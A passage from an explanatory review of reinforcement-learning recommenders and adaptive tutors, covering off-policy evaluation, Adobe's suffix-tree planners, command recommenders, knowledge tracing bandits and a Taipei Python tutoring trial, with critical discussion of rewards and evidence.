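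A similar pattern appears in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). In its offline comparison, a conventional ranking model had the highest CTR. Most of the reinforcement-learning models produced longer sessions with a lower CTR, and total watch time was about the same.

The bank results are estimates from logs, since neither recommender served customers in these experiments. The researchers published the comparison as curves without giving the size of the gap. A higher lower bound also doesn't prove that a policy is better. If one policy's true LTV is probably above 4.5 clicks per 100 visitors and another's is probably above 4.7, the first policy could still have the higher LTV. Testing the difference between the two would have compared them more directly.

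Some of the planner's lead may also come from how it was selected, rather than from looking ahead. The researchers ran several rounds of fitted Q iteration and kept the result with the highest estimated LTV, but they trained the short-sighted recommender only once. As at the bookstore, a version with the same training procedure and γ = 0 would have separated the two effects.

The long-term reward is still a count of clicks, so LTV would give a click on an expensive loan that a customer doesn't need the same value as a click on a savings account that suits her.

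### Deploying a policy only when the bound allows it

A company can use a lower bound to decide when to switch policies, replacing the current one only if the new one's bound is at least as high as the current performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turned this rule into an algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. It uses a fifth of the recorded histories to search for one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the company keeps its current policy.

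The procedure tests only one policy because each additional test adds another chance of approving a bad one. With a permitted error rate of 5%, testing two bad policies on the same data can raise the chance of approving at least one to 10%. Repeating the whole procedure as new data come in has the same effect. The original paper put the risk over any number of rounds at no more than twice the error rate for one round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to the number of rounds times the error rate, so after ten rounds at 5% the guarantee allows up to a 50% chance of at least one bad policy. Error rates in the simulations were much lower, at under 0.6% per test problem.

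These guarantees can require a lot of data. In a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, Thomas and colleagues compared an existing ad policy that averaged 0.0765 clicks per person over 20 visits with a new one that averaged 0.086, about 12% more. They needed 2 million recorded histories before the strict 95% bound exceeded the existing policy's rate, and it was then only 0.077. With 5 million, it reached 0.0803. The company had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could feasibly collect that much data, but the first bank's random group had only about 20,000 visits in total.

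The guarantees also assume that customers will keep behaving as they did when the company collected the data. Thomas and colleagues point out that companies often retrain their ad systems daily because customers' behavior changes. A bound calculated before a change in interest rates may be of little use for predicting how people respond to mortgage offers afterwards.

### Longer histories

More recent work explains why evaluation gets so hard when people do come back often. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call it the "curse of horizon". If no single ratio exceeds $C$, the error of importance sampling over $H$ steps with $n$ histories is at most proportional to

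$$\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}}$$

so the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their example has one state and two actions, with a log that chose between the actions at random. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action for 20 steps, importance sampling has to wait for a history that did exactly that, which happens about once in a million. Yet the problem is trivial, because averaging the rewards that followed the first action gives the answer.

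Importance sampling can't use this shortcut because it ignores states and treats every sequence as different. Fitted Q evaluation, a relative of the banks' planner that estimates the value of a given policy, can combine information from any histories that pass through the same state. But it needs a state description that captures everything relevant about the person, data on the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take there, and a family of models flexible enough to represent every intermediate step of the calculation. A bank may not meet the first requirement if, for example, it doesn't know whether a customer is about to buy a house.

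Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) address this problem of hidden states in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, which studies how late food deliveries at Uber affect later orders. They estimate the effect of a small change in the rate of delays. Their method compares what customers do over a fixed period after late and punctual deliveries, adjusting for the fact that some kinds of order are late more often. Each order needs only one weight, so the method doesn't multiply weights together. This works if delays are effectively random after adjusting for factors such as the time of day and the size of the order, and if their effects fade with time. The researchers checked the method in a simulator but could not publish Uber's results. A bank could use the same approach to estimate what would happen if it showed the borrowing guide slightly more often, but not to evaluate a radically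 new plan.

Another option is to accept some bias in exchange for less noise. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses histories of 256 puzzles from Chess.com, for which full importance weights are impractical. Its estimates cover 32 steps and use only the current puzzle's ratio, limited to between 0.1 and 10. But the discarded ratios account for how different earlier puzzles would have changed the player's situation, which a planner is supposed to influence.

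Researchers can also train a model of users and test policies on it. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that its planner got 9.1% more video views of at least ten seconds than a greedy policy in simulated sessions. The reliability of such a figure depends on the simulator. Matveev and colleagues estimated their music planner's reward per session in three ways. They got 1.47 with importance sampling, 0.54 with a model of listeners, and 0.63 with a "doubly robust" method that uses recorded outcomes to correct the model's errors. The existing system's reward in the logs was 0.59. The planner ranked above two conventional recommenders under all three methods, but its estimated reward ranged from slightly below the existing system's to two and a half times as high. Matveev and colleagues conclude that such estimates can't fully replace an A/B test.

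A company can make later evaluation easier by planning its randomisation in advance, which is the subject of *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026). If it doesn't know which policies it will want to test, it can show every offer equally often, which limits the ratio for one visit to at most the number of offers, as Jiang and Xie note. The banks did this for their random groups, although those customers saw less suitable offers as a result. For some of its other products, Adobe had no record of recommendations and had to plan using data on what people did without any.

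## Software tutorials and sightseeing routes: planning from recorded click streams

Adobe's researchers also worked on recommenders for a video tutorial website and a professional multimedia editor. According to *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they wanted the tutorial site to turn novices into experts and the editor to make people more productive by suggesting which tool to use next. Unlike clicks or profit, skill and productivity benefit the user whether or not she spends more time with the product.

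The researchers had plenty of data on both products, but the logs were "passive", meaning they listed what people had watched or used, in order, and contained no recommendations. Adobe therefore couldn't use the importance sampling it had used for the banks, because there were no logged recommendations to reweight. The bookstore had faced the same problem and guessed how much a recommendation would raise the chance of a purchase. Adobe's researchers replaced the guess with a number that the system learns for each user. Theocharous, Vlassis and Wen (2017), in *An Interactive Points of Interest Guidance System*, first used the method to guide people between sights.

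### Histories of different lengths

The first step is to predict what people do without advice. The bookstore's states always held the last three items, which is too many where data is scarce and may be too few where it is plentiful. A probabilistic suffix tree is an n-gram model in which n varies. It stores some recent histories, called suffixes, along with the probability of every possible next item after each one. It predicts from the longest stored suffix that matches the end of the user's history.

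Take a site with three tutorials, on filters, layers and masks, which people may watch more than once. (A mask hides part of an image, and it is easier to understand for someone who knows about layers.) With invented numbers, a small tree might hold the following:

| Watched most recently | Filters next | Layers next | Masks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Layers | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
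| Layers, then filters | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

When someone has just watched filters, the model uses the third row if she watched layers immediately before and the first row otherwise. The tree has no separate row for people who watched filters and then layers, so they get the same predictions as everyone else who has just watched layers.

A bigger tree always fits the old data at least as well, but some of its branches will only record coincidences. Theocharous and colleagues, in their 2020 review of Adobe's work, choose the size with a score called the corrected Akaike information criterion:

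$$2k-2\log L+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters in the tree, $n$ is the number of observations and $L$ is the probability that the tree assigns to the recorded sequences. Lower scores are better, so a new branch has to improve the predictions enough to make up for its extra parameters.

### How readily a user follows advice

The second step turns these predictions into a model of how people respond to recommendations. It adds one parameter, θ, which the researchers call the "propensity to listen". If $P(s\mid X)$ is the chance that a user with history $X$ goes on to item $s$ without advice, her chance after the system recommends item $a$ is

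$$P(s\mid X,a,\theta)=\begin{cases}P(s\mid X)^{1/\theta} & \text{if } s=a\\ P(s\mid X)/z(\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with

$$z(\theta)=\frac{1-P(a\mid X)}{1-P(a\mid X)^{1/\theta}}$$

The number $z$ scales down the probabilities of the other items so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. A user with θ = 1 ignores recommendations, because the formula leaves her probabilities unchanged. For a user with θ = 2, the formula takes the square root of the recommended item's probability. If she has just watched filters, recommending layers raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.50. The formula divides the other two probabilities by 1.5, which lowers filters from 0.74 to 0.49 and masks from 0.01 to 0.007.

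The formula is convenient but relies on strong assumptions about people. The same θ applies to every item, so it can't describe someone who trusts the site's advice about filters but not about layers. A large θ also sharply raises the probability of unlikely items. With θ = 10, an item's probability rises from 2% to 68%. In the bookstore example, a recommendation raised it from 2% to 6%, which corresponds to a θ of only about 1.4. But if nobody in the logs went from one tutorial to another, and the tree gives that step a probability of zero, it stays at zero for every θ. The best course for a novice may be one that no past user has followed, and the model would give it a probability of zero.

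### A plan for each kind of user

The third step builds a separate Markov decision process for each of a few possible values of θ. The states are the suffixes in the tree, and the actions are to recommend an item or to recommend nothing. When the user watches something, the system adds it to her history and looks for the longest stored suffix, which becomes her next state. The probability of reaching state $x'$ is therefore the sum over all items that lead there:

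$$p(x'\mid x,a,\theta)=\sum_s \mathbf{1}\{x'=\text{suffix}(x,s)\}\;P(s\mid x,a,\theta)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Policy iteration, the method used at the bookstore, then finds the best policy for each θ before any user arrives.

Suppose that a user with θ = 2 has just watched filters and has time for two more tutorials. The designer wants her to reach masks, so the reward is 1 if she does, and the session ends there. A short-sighted recommender suggests masks at once, because nothing else has a better chance of an immediate reward. That raises the chance of masks from 0.01 to 0.10, and if she watches something else, the recommender suggests masks again. Her overall chance of reaching masks is

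$$0.10+0.673\times0.10+0.227\times0.60\approx0.30$$

where 0.673 and 0.227 are her chances of watching filters or layers first, and 0.60 is the chance that she follows a recommendation of masks after layers. The planner recommends layers first and masks second:

$$0.007+0.493\times0.10+0.50\times0.60\approx0.36$$

It gives up almost all of the chance of an immediate reward to bring her to a point where the next recommendation is far more likely to succeed. For a user with θ = 1, the chance is about 0.11 whatever the system recommends.

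### Learning who listens

A new user's θ is unknown, so the last step is to learn it from how she responds. Theocharous, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning*, start with a probability for each possible θ and update it after every step by Bayes' rule:

$$P_t(\theta)\propto P_0(\theta)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(s_\tau\mid X_\tau,a_\tau,\theta)$$

A value of θ becomes more credible if the user's action was likely under that value. For example, the system might start out considering θ = 1 and θ = 2 equally likely. If it recommends the tutorial on layers after the one on filters and she watches it, the probability of θ = 2 rises from 50% to 67%. If she then follows a recommendation for the tutorial on masks, the probability rises to 77%.

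The system must choose a policy while it is still uncertain about θ. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one θ at random according to the current probabilities and follows the best policy for that value. With the probabilities at 67% and 33%, the system would treat her as a listener two times out of three. The random draws make the system explore, but less so as one value becomes nearly certain.

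The algorithm draws a new θ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each policy stays in place twice as long as the one before. It updates the probabilities after every step but makes only ten draws in the first 1,000 steps. This saves computation and gives a multi-step plan time to work.

The researchers demonstrated the second advantage with a simulated swimmer in a river. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is 2,000 times as large. In one version, the two possible values of θ describe the same current near the left end but different currents further on, and the best starting direction is left under one value and right under the other. A learner that redraws θ at every step keeps turning round before it gets far enough to find out which value is right. The learner with longer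 intervals between draws did much better.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses on average by not knowing θ from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. With a hundred times as many steps, the limit on total loss is about ten times higher, and the limit on average loss per step is about a tenth as high. The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of items, because the algorithm has only one number to learn. It is lower if behaviour changes little with θ and if the probabilities settle quickly on the true value.

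This guarantee is less useful for a short visit. If someone watches six tutorials, the system draws θ only three times, at steps 1, 2 and 4. The proof for recommendations also assumes that every step includes one, and that no item has a chance close to 0 or 1. The system learns nothing about θ from a step without a recommendation, because all users then behave the same way in the model. If it draws θ = 1 and recommendations carry a penalty, it makes none until the next draw, so it can't learn before then that the user would have followed them.

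A more general weakness is that posterior sampling never makes a recommendation just to learn from the response. In their review, Theocharous and colleagues compare it with a planner that accounts for the value of information. In a test with five places of limited capacity and 50 simulated users of three types, posterior sampling collected significantly less reward than the planner.

The guarantee also assumes that the advice formula is known. In the published NIPS reviews of the conference version, *Scalar Posterior Sampling with Applications* (2018), one reviewer called it "quite a restrictive assumption" that the algorithm must already know how θ affects behaviour. The reviewer also objected that the paper applied its theory to recommendations without testing the algorithm on them.

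### A simulated trip around Melbourne

The review by Theocharous and colleagues does include such a test. They used Flickr photos, whose times and locations show where people went and in what order. After cleaning, the data contained 7,246 sequences of visits to 88 places near Melbourne. The reward for a place was its popularity in the data, scaled from 0 to 1. Each recommendation reduced the reward by 0.2, and recommending a place in the user's current suffix reduced it by another 0.4.

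The average rewards were as follows:

| | Greedy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model known from the start | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model still to be learned | 0.32 | 0.42 |

When the policies knew the model, the planner's average was 11% higher than the greedy policy's. When they had to learn it, the lead grew to 31%, because uncertainty about the user lowered the planner's average by 0.08 and the greedy policy's by 0.13. The review gives no margins of error for these averages and doesn't explain why the greedy policy lost more.

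The test used simulated tourists who followed the planner's own suffix tree and advice formula, which gave the planner the same kind of advantage as in the bookstore's simulation. The possible values of θ were 1, 10 and 20, and tourists with θ = 1 ignored recommendations completely. With 88 places, the average chance of going to any one of them next is about 1%. If such a place was recommended, a tourist with θ = 10 would go there 63% of the time, and one with θ = 20 would go 79% of the time. Planning is much more powerful when users follow recommendations this often.

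### When to recommend nothing

People who get too many recommendations may stop paying attention to them, which Theocharous and colleagues call recommendation fatigue. In a run with a penalty of 0.3 per recommendation, the greedy policy alternated between places 72 and 71 without a break. The planner repeatedly recommended place 72, then place 51, then nothing, and still earned more reward than the greedy policy.

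In the tutorial example, recommending nothing can be the better choice. Suppose that each recommendation subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The planner still suggests layers first. If the user watches it, the planner suggests masks, since this raises the chance of masks from 0.36 to 0.60. If she watches filters again instead, the planner suggests nothing, because raising the chance of masks from 0.01 to 0.10 doesn't justify the deduction. The average reward after deductions is 0.16.

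In this example, the short-sighted recommender makes no recommendation at first. Suggesting masks would bring a reward of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.10, for a net reward of zero, while waiting has a 0.01 chance of a reward. It ends up with an average reward of 0.14. A recommender can therefore wait without planning ahead. Near Melbourne, the greedy policy always had a place worth recommending for its immediate reward, but the planner sometimes did better by waiting.

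Neither model represents user fatigue. The simulated tourist's θ is the same after a hundred recommendations as after one, and the fixed penalty for each recommendation is the designer's estimate of how annoying it is. To account for fatigue, the planner would need a state that includes how many recommendations the user has had recently, and a θ that falls as that number rises, much as Google's users learned to ignore bad ads. It could then save its recommendations for when they matter most.

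The repeating pattern also looks odd as sightseeing advice. At the fourth step, the planner recommends the same place as at the first, which a tourist following the advice would have just visited. This is probably because the penalty for repeats applies only to places in the current suffix, which may be too short to include a visit from three steps earlier.

Adobe did test a related system with people. In *Personalizable and Interactive Sequence Recommender System*, Du, Malik and colleagues (2018) used data from real visitors to Melbourne and gave 12 participants either an ordinary recommender or one that explained its suggestions and let them adjust it. Those with the adjustable version better understood how the suggestions were made, felt more confident about following them and were more involved in the decision. These results are useful for interface design, but the study didn't measure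 whether anyone had a better trip.

### Ordering 1,498 tutorials

The tests closest to Adobe's original goals used much larger logs. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 29 million clicks from three months on the tutorial site and more than 1.75 billion from one month in the editing software. The researchers dropped items with fewer than 100 clicks, which left 1,498 tutorials and 1,843 tools. They then turned the logs into MDPs using an n-gram model like the one used for the bookstore.

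With so many possible actions, an ordinary learning algorithm would need to try each tutorial many times to learn its effects. The paper's method places every tutorial at a point in a small space, where tutorials with similar effects on the user's state are close together. It learns these positions by predicting which tutorial came between a user's state before a step and the state after it. The policy then picks a point in this space, and a second function turns the point into an actual tutorial. What the system learns about one tutorial on layers therefore also improves its estimates for similar ones.

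Learning the positions doesn't require any rewards, which helped because only 5% of the items had one. On the tutorial site, the reward was based on an indirect measure of a tutorial's difficulty. In the editor, it was based on the popularity of the final outcomes people reached.

The new method collected up to twice as much reward as standard reinforcement learning in the tutorial model and up to three times as much in the editing model. The standard methods performed poorly with so many actions and mostly chose items with a high immediate reward. Both comparisons used models built from logs, so no user received a recommendation, and neither comparison measured whether people learned more or finished a job sooner. The reward in the tutorial model was based on difficulty, so doubling it doesn't mean that novices would learn twice as much.

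In a follow-up described in the review, the researchers split the catalogue into five parts and added them one at a time, as if new tutorials were coming out. After each addition, their method first learned where the new items belonged, then kept improving its existing policy. It earned almost twice as much reward as methods that started again or just added the new items to the old policy. This would be useful on a real site, but the test used the same simulated users and rewards.

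### Command recommendations in design software

Studies of AutoCAD, a technical drawing program, did reach real users. AutoCAD has hundreds of commands, and people can work for years without discovering one that would help them. *Deploying CommunityCommands* (Li, Matejka and colleagues, 2015) describes a recommender that suggests commands inside the program. OWL, an earlier system for Microsoft Office, compared each person's habits with the average and suggested using some commands more and others less, which assumes that everyone in an organisation should work the same way. CommunityCommands instead uses collaborative filtering.

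It starts by rating how characteristic each command is of each user:

$$\text{rating}=\frac{\text{times the user ran the command}}{\text{all commands the user ran}}\times\log\frac{\text{all users}}{\text{users of the command}}$$

A command that everybody uses gets a rating of zero, however often a person runs it. A command that makes up 2% of the commands someone runs, but that only one person in a hundred has used, gets 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09. The system treats commands as similar if the same people have high ratings for them. It then suggests commands that the user hasn't run in her current session but that are similar to ones she has. It doesn't plan what she should learn afterwards.

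Li, Matejka and colleagues report in *Design and Evaluation of a Command Recommendation System for Software Applications* (2011) that this approach produced 2.1 times as many good suggestions as existing techniques in a user study. In a later six-week study, people used significantly more distinct commands. During a year of public release, more than 1,100 people used the recommender, which made more than 55,000 recommendations. The list of figures on Justin Matejka's page for the paper indicates that the later analysis also looked at how many of the suggested commands people adopted.

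Adoption is better evidence of usefulness than a click, because the person has to actually use the command. But it doesn't show that the person has become more productive. A new command may save someone an hour a week, or they may try it a few times and finish the drawing no sooner. To distinguish these cases, a study would have to measure how long people take to finish comparable drawings and how good the results are.

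More recent work has focused on prediction. In *Predictive Modeling*, Du, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on six months of logs from Vectorworks, a program for designing buildings. The cleaned logs contained 375 million entries and 4,939 different commands. The network's ten best guesses included the user's next command about 84% of the time. They cite an older test in which the figure for CommunityCommands was 21%.

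These percentages are not a fair comparison of how useful the two systems are. The Vectorworks model gets credit for predicting that someone will run "Move" or "Resize" again, and it learns rare, specialised commands less well. CommunityCommands looks for commands the person isn't already using, which are harder to predict and more likely to teach her something. A correct prediction can still save time if it makes the next command easier to reach. But Du, Deng and colleagues tested the predictions on recorded work, built a prototype and left user trials for later.

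### Where should the reward come from?

The evidence on real users therefore covers only which commands people used and how they felt about the advice. Such tests are scarce partly because of cost, but also because a passive log doesn't show which actions would have taught people most, only what they did. The designer has to get the reward from another source.

Difficulty is a poor measure of skill because a novice who sits through an advanced tutorial without understanding it earns the system the same reward as one who masters it. A planner that maximises difficulty would take people to the hardest tutorials as quickly as they would accept, and this would count as success in the simulation. Rewarding popular outcomes favours what most people already make, which may not be what this user wants to make, and doesn't account for how long it took her.

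Even with a better reward, the logs can give the planner wrong estimates of what a recommendation leads to. In the example, 36% of people who watched layers went on to masks. Suppose that 40 out of 100 viewers were experienced and 30 of them went on, while only six of the 60 novices did. A novice's chance of going on is then 10%. With θ = 2, recommending masks to her raises this to 32%, but the planner predicts 60%. The model assumes that someone who watches a tutorial because of a recommendation will carry on like the people who chose it themselves. A longer history may show who is experienced, but a new visitor doesn't have one.

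Logs contain some information about success, though the people building a recommender may discard it. Du, Deng and colleagues removed every action that a user had undone, along with the "undo" itself, to get a clean record of the intended work. The raw Vectorworks logs contained about 36 million undo events, or one for every 38 tool and menu entries. If a recommendation led to fewer undone actions, that would be some evidence that it had helped, though the measure would be rough because designers also undo actions when trying out alternatives.

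The user could also say what she wants. In an Adobe patent application, Du, Lee and colleagues describe a recommender that changes its reward function when a user enters her preferences. Someone who needs to learn masks for work could then get a different course than a user who only wants to brighten holiday photos. The user then sets the goal, but the system still can't tell whether she has reached it.

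To optimize for learning, the site would need to measure skill, for example with a short editing task before and after a course. It could then vary the order of the tutorials at random and reward the planner for the improvement in skill instead of for the tutorials watched. This is much easier with practice exercises, because each answer already tests the learner's skill.

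## Practice exercises: choosing for skill gained

Practice exercises are well suited to studying a better reward separately from a longer planning horizon. An online tutor can optimize for skill instead of clicks and still choose one exercise at a time, or it can plan a whole sequence. Researchers can then check the result with an exam that the tutor did not use to choose exercises.

### Estimating skill from answers

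De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit (2026), in *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems*, describe a recommender for maths exercises whose reward is the student's gain in skill:

$$r_t=K_t-K_{t-1}$$

Here $K_{t-1}$ and $K_t$ are the estimated probabilities, before and after the exercise, that the student has mastered the skill it practises. The estimates come from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model from the 1990s in which a student either has mastered a skill or hasn't. A student who hasn't can still guess the right answer, with probability $G$, and one who has can slip, with probability $S$. After a right answer, Bayes' rule raises the estimate from $K$ to

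$$K'=\frac{K(1-S)}{K(1-S)+(1-K)\,G}$$

The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise itself, with probability $T$, so the new estimate is $K'+(1-K')\,T$.

In an invented example, suppose the estimate is 0.40, with $S$ = 0.1, $G$ = 0.2 and $T$ = 0.1. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.775, for a reward of 0.375. A wrong answer lowers it to about 0.17, for a reward of −0.23. Most of this change reflects new information about what the student already knew, rather than learning. Under the model, she has a 48% chance of answering correctly, so the average reward is 0.06, which is the chance that she lacked the skill and picked it up from the exercise (0.6 × 0.1).

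### A bandit that aims for skill

The recommender chooses exercises by linear Thompson sampling, a contextual bandit method closely related to the one Li and colleagues used for Yahoo's news. For each exercise $a$ it keeps a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list of numbers $b_a$, which starts at zero. Each recommendation takes three steps:

1. For every exercise, draw a set of weights $\theta_a$ at random from a bell curve with mean $A_a^{-1}b_a$ and covariance $v^2A_a^{-1}$.
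2. Multiply the weights by the student's features $x$ and recommend the exercise with the highest score, $x^\top\theta_a$.
3. Observe the skill gain $r$, then add $xx^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r\,x$ to $b_a$ for that exercise.

If the only feature were the number 1, an exercise with past gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 would have $A$ = 4 and $b$ = 0.6. Its draws would centre on 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.025 if $v$ = 0.05, the value that worked best in tuning. An untried exercise would have draws centred on 0 with twice that standard deviation, which gives it a small chance of coming first.

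The data came from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor that American middle schools used between 2004 and 2006. After cleaning, the data included 1,250 students, 2,600 exercises and 102 skills. The features described each student's background, general ability and usual behaviour, including how often they seemed bored or confused. De Kerpel and colleagues used the first 85% of each student's history for training and tuning, and the rest for testing.

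| Policy | Average skill gain |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with student features | 0.198 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 0.172 |
| Collaborative filtering by similar exercises | 0.170 |
| Collaborative filtering by similar students | 0.164 |

This bandit plans only one exercise ahead, but it isn't rewarded for clicks. It gets no reward for an exercise that students enjoy but learn nothing from. Earlier educational bandits were rewarded for clicks or correct answers, and a system can get many correct answers by recommending exercises that students can already do.

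The comparison suggests that using information about the student helps, but it doesn't measure the benefit of replacing clicks with skill gain, because all four policies in the table used skill gain as their reward. Even the benefit of using student information is uncertain, because the test used old logs and the paper doesn't explain how it scored a recommended exercise that the student hadn't done at that point. The features also leave out the student's current mastery of the particular skill, so the algorithm has no direct measure of whether she has finished with fractions but barely started on angles.

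A more serious problem is that De Kerpel and colleagues kept only the records in which estimated skill had risen. Suppose one exercise raises the estimate by 0.30 half the time and lowers it by 0.20 the other half, while another raises it by 0.10 every time. The first raises the estimate by 0.05 on average, half as much as the second. If the records with losses are dropped, the first exercise's average gain becomes 0.30, and it appears three times as good as the second.

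### When order matters

If a tutor counts both rises and falls, the gains in a skill over a course add up to the difference between its final and initial levels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(K_t-K_{t-1})=K_T-K_0$$

Maximising the total is therefore a sensible goal. But taking the largest gain at each step doesn't always produce the largest total.

Suppose a pupil has time for two exercises before a test. Decimals would add 2 marks and fractions would add 1. Ratios would add 1 mark, or 5 if she practised fractions first. A one-step rule picks the largest immediate gain, so it starts with decimals, and the second exercise then adds only 1 mark, for a total of 3. A planner picks fractions and then ratios, for a total of 6.

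Order also matters because people forget. Psychologists have known since the 1880s that repetitions work better when spaced out. Suppose practising a foreign word once gives a student a 40% chance of remembering it next week. Repeating it immediately adds 10 percentage points, and repeating it after practising another word adds 30. With two words and four turns, she remembers an average of 1.0 words after the order A, A, B, B and 1.4 after A, B, A, B. Bayesian knowledge tracing doesn't model forgetting, so if her answers were the same, it would give both orders the same final estimates. A planner using it would therefore miss the benefit of spacing, even if it planned many exercises ahead.

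A one-step rule can do well here if its reward accounts for forgetting. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught German vocabulary using a model in which a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His program always chose the word most likely to become permanently learned on the next turn. On a later test, its students did 108% better than students who got the words in random order, while students who chose their own words did 53% better than the random-order group.

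### Trials against sensible fixed orders

In 1960, the year he published policy iteration, now a standard planning method, Ronald Howard also wrote a two-page paper suggesting that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments on teaching policies derived from data, and just over half found that such a policy beat every alternative tested. But of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for all students or for weaker ones, 17 had compared the new policy only with random order or other weak policies.

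The results also depended on the material. Policies derived from data won in 11 of 14 experiments on vocabulary and similar tasks, where each item is more or less independent and psychologists have good models of forgetting. In experiments on topics that build on each other, such as fractions, these policies never clearly beat all the alternatives. This counts against planning, which should help most when topics have prerequisites. The likely reason is that researchers don't have good enough models of how one topic affects another.

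A trial with 220 pupils learning fractions shows how such models fail. It tested a new policy that gave the quickest exercises first and skipped skills that pupils seemed to have mastered. Simulations with several models had mostly predicted that the policy would add at least one point on a 16-point test, but pupils taught with it scored 7.97, and those given a simpler order of exercises scored 8.12. The exercises had been quick in the earlier data partly because pupils had done them after a lot of practice, and they took much longer at the start of the course.

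More recent results are mixed. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), students whose support was adapted using Bayesian knowledge tracing averaged 72.3 on the final problems, compared with 65.7 for the control group. A version based on deep reinforcement learning also beat the control group but did not differ significantly from the simpler Bayesian version. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) compared two learned policies with an expert policy, with about 27 students in each group. All three groups improved, and the expert group improved least. However, these results compare each group's scores before and after, which is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly.

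A fixed order can be hard to beat even in simulation. *CANINE* (2026), a study of coaching people to use a robot guide dog, simulated learners with 15 sub-skills to master. Cycling through the sub-skills in a fixed order had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 93.6% for choosing the sub-skill with the highest expected progress and 66.0% for a greedy curriculum.

### Five months of Python in Taipei

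*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of exercise order alone. Students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with the same videos and AI chatbot for questions. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each module, and a planner chose the problems for the other half.

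The planner describes a student by $E$, the number of serious attempts she would need to solve a standard problem. After a problem of difficulty $a$, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), this falls to

$$E_{t+1}=c+(E_t-c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2+a)}$$

where $c$ is the lowest number she will reach and $\tau$ is her learning speed. With $E$ = 6, $c$ = 2 and $\tau$ = 0.2, an easy problem lowers $E$ to 5.1 and a very hard one to 3.7. A language model counts her serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fix typos or formatting, and the planner uses the count to update its estimates. For each difficulty level it then simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems and chooses the level with the highest average reward.

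The reward is 1 if the exercise's difficulty matches what the designers considered right for the student's current skill, and it falls by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. This makes planning many steps ahead much less important, because choosing the matching level every time earns the maximum reward at every step. If the system knew the student's skill exactly, looking ahead would add nothing. In simulations based on pilot data, the ten-step planner averaged a reward of 0.942, and a one-step version averaged 0.931.

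On a written exam without computers, the planner's students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. That is about 3.5 points on a 100-point exam, where the comparison group averaged 32. The gain came mostly from beginners (0.215), while students with some Python experience improved almost no more than their comparison group (0.008). The main analysis covers 770 students and excludes those in their final year, because the planner started late for them. Including them lowers the estimate to about 0.12, which is not significant at the 5% level.

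Chung and colleagues list four earlier trials that compared adaptive systems with exercises ordered by difficulty, and none found a significant difference in test scores. But those trials had only 69 to 212 students each, too few to reliably detect an effect the size of the one found in Taipei.

The Taipei result is good evidence that a tutor can improve on a sensible fixed order without rewarding clicks. It is much weaker evidence that planning ahead helps, because the trial did not include the one-step version. Some of the gain may also have come from harder problems. The planner's students completed about as many problems as the others, but their problems were harder on average, and they spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues interpret the extra effort as greater engagement, but harder problems also take more effort. They used data from 28 pilot students to try to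 rule out difficulty as the explanation, but that sample is too small to settle the question. A fixed order that reached hard problems sooner might have done nearly as well.

### Inferring skill without tests

Most activities, including the tutorials and editing tools in Adobe's logs, don't have right and wrong answers. In *Toward Recommendation for Upskilling*, Umemoto, Milo and Kitsuregawa instead infer skill from people's choices. They assume that novices mostly cook simple dishes, while skilled cooks make both simple and elaborate ones.

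Their model gives each person a skill level at each point in time, which can stay the same or rise by one but never fall. Each level has its own probabilities for the features of the items people choose, such as a recipe's ingredients and number of steps. If $L(n,s)$ is the log-probability of the best explanation of someone's first $n$ choices that ends at level $s$, then

$$L(n,s)=\max\{L(n-1,s),\,L(n-1,s-1)\}+\log P(i_n\mid s)$$

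where $i_n$ is the $n$th item. Working through the history and then tracing the best path back gives a level for every choice. The method then re-estimates the probabilities for each level and repeats both steps until they settle. An item's difficulty is the typical skill of the people who choose it.

Suppose level 1 cooks choose an elaborate dish 20% of the time and level 2 cooks choose one 70% of the time. A cook makes two simple dishes, then an elaborate one, a simple one and another elaborate one. The most likely explanation is that she reached level 2 after the second dish. The later simple dish doesn't mean she fell back to level 1, because level 2 cooks make simple dishes too.

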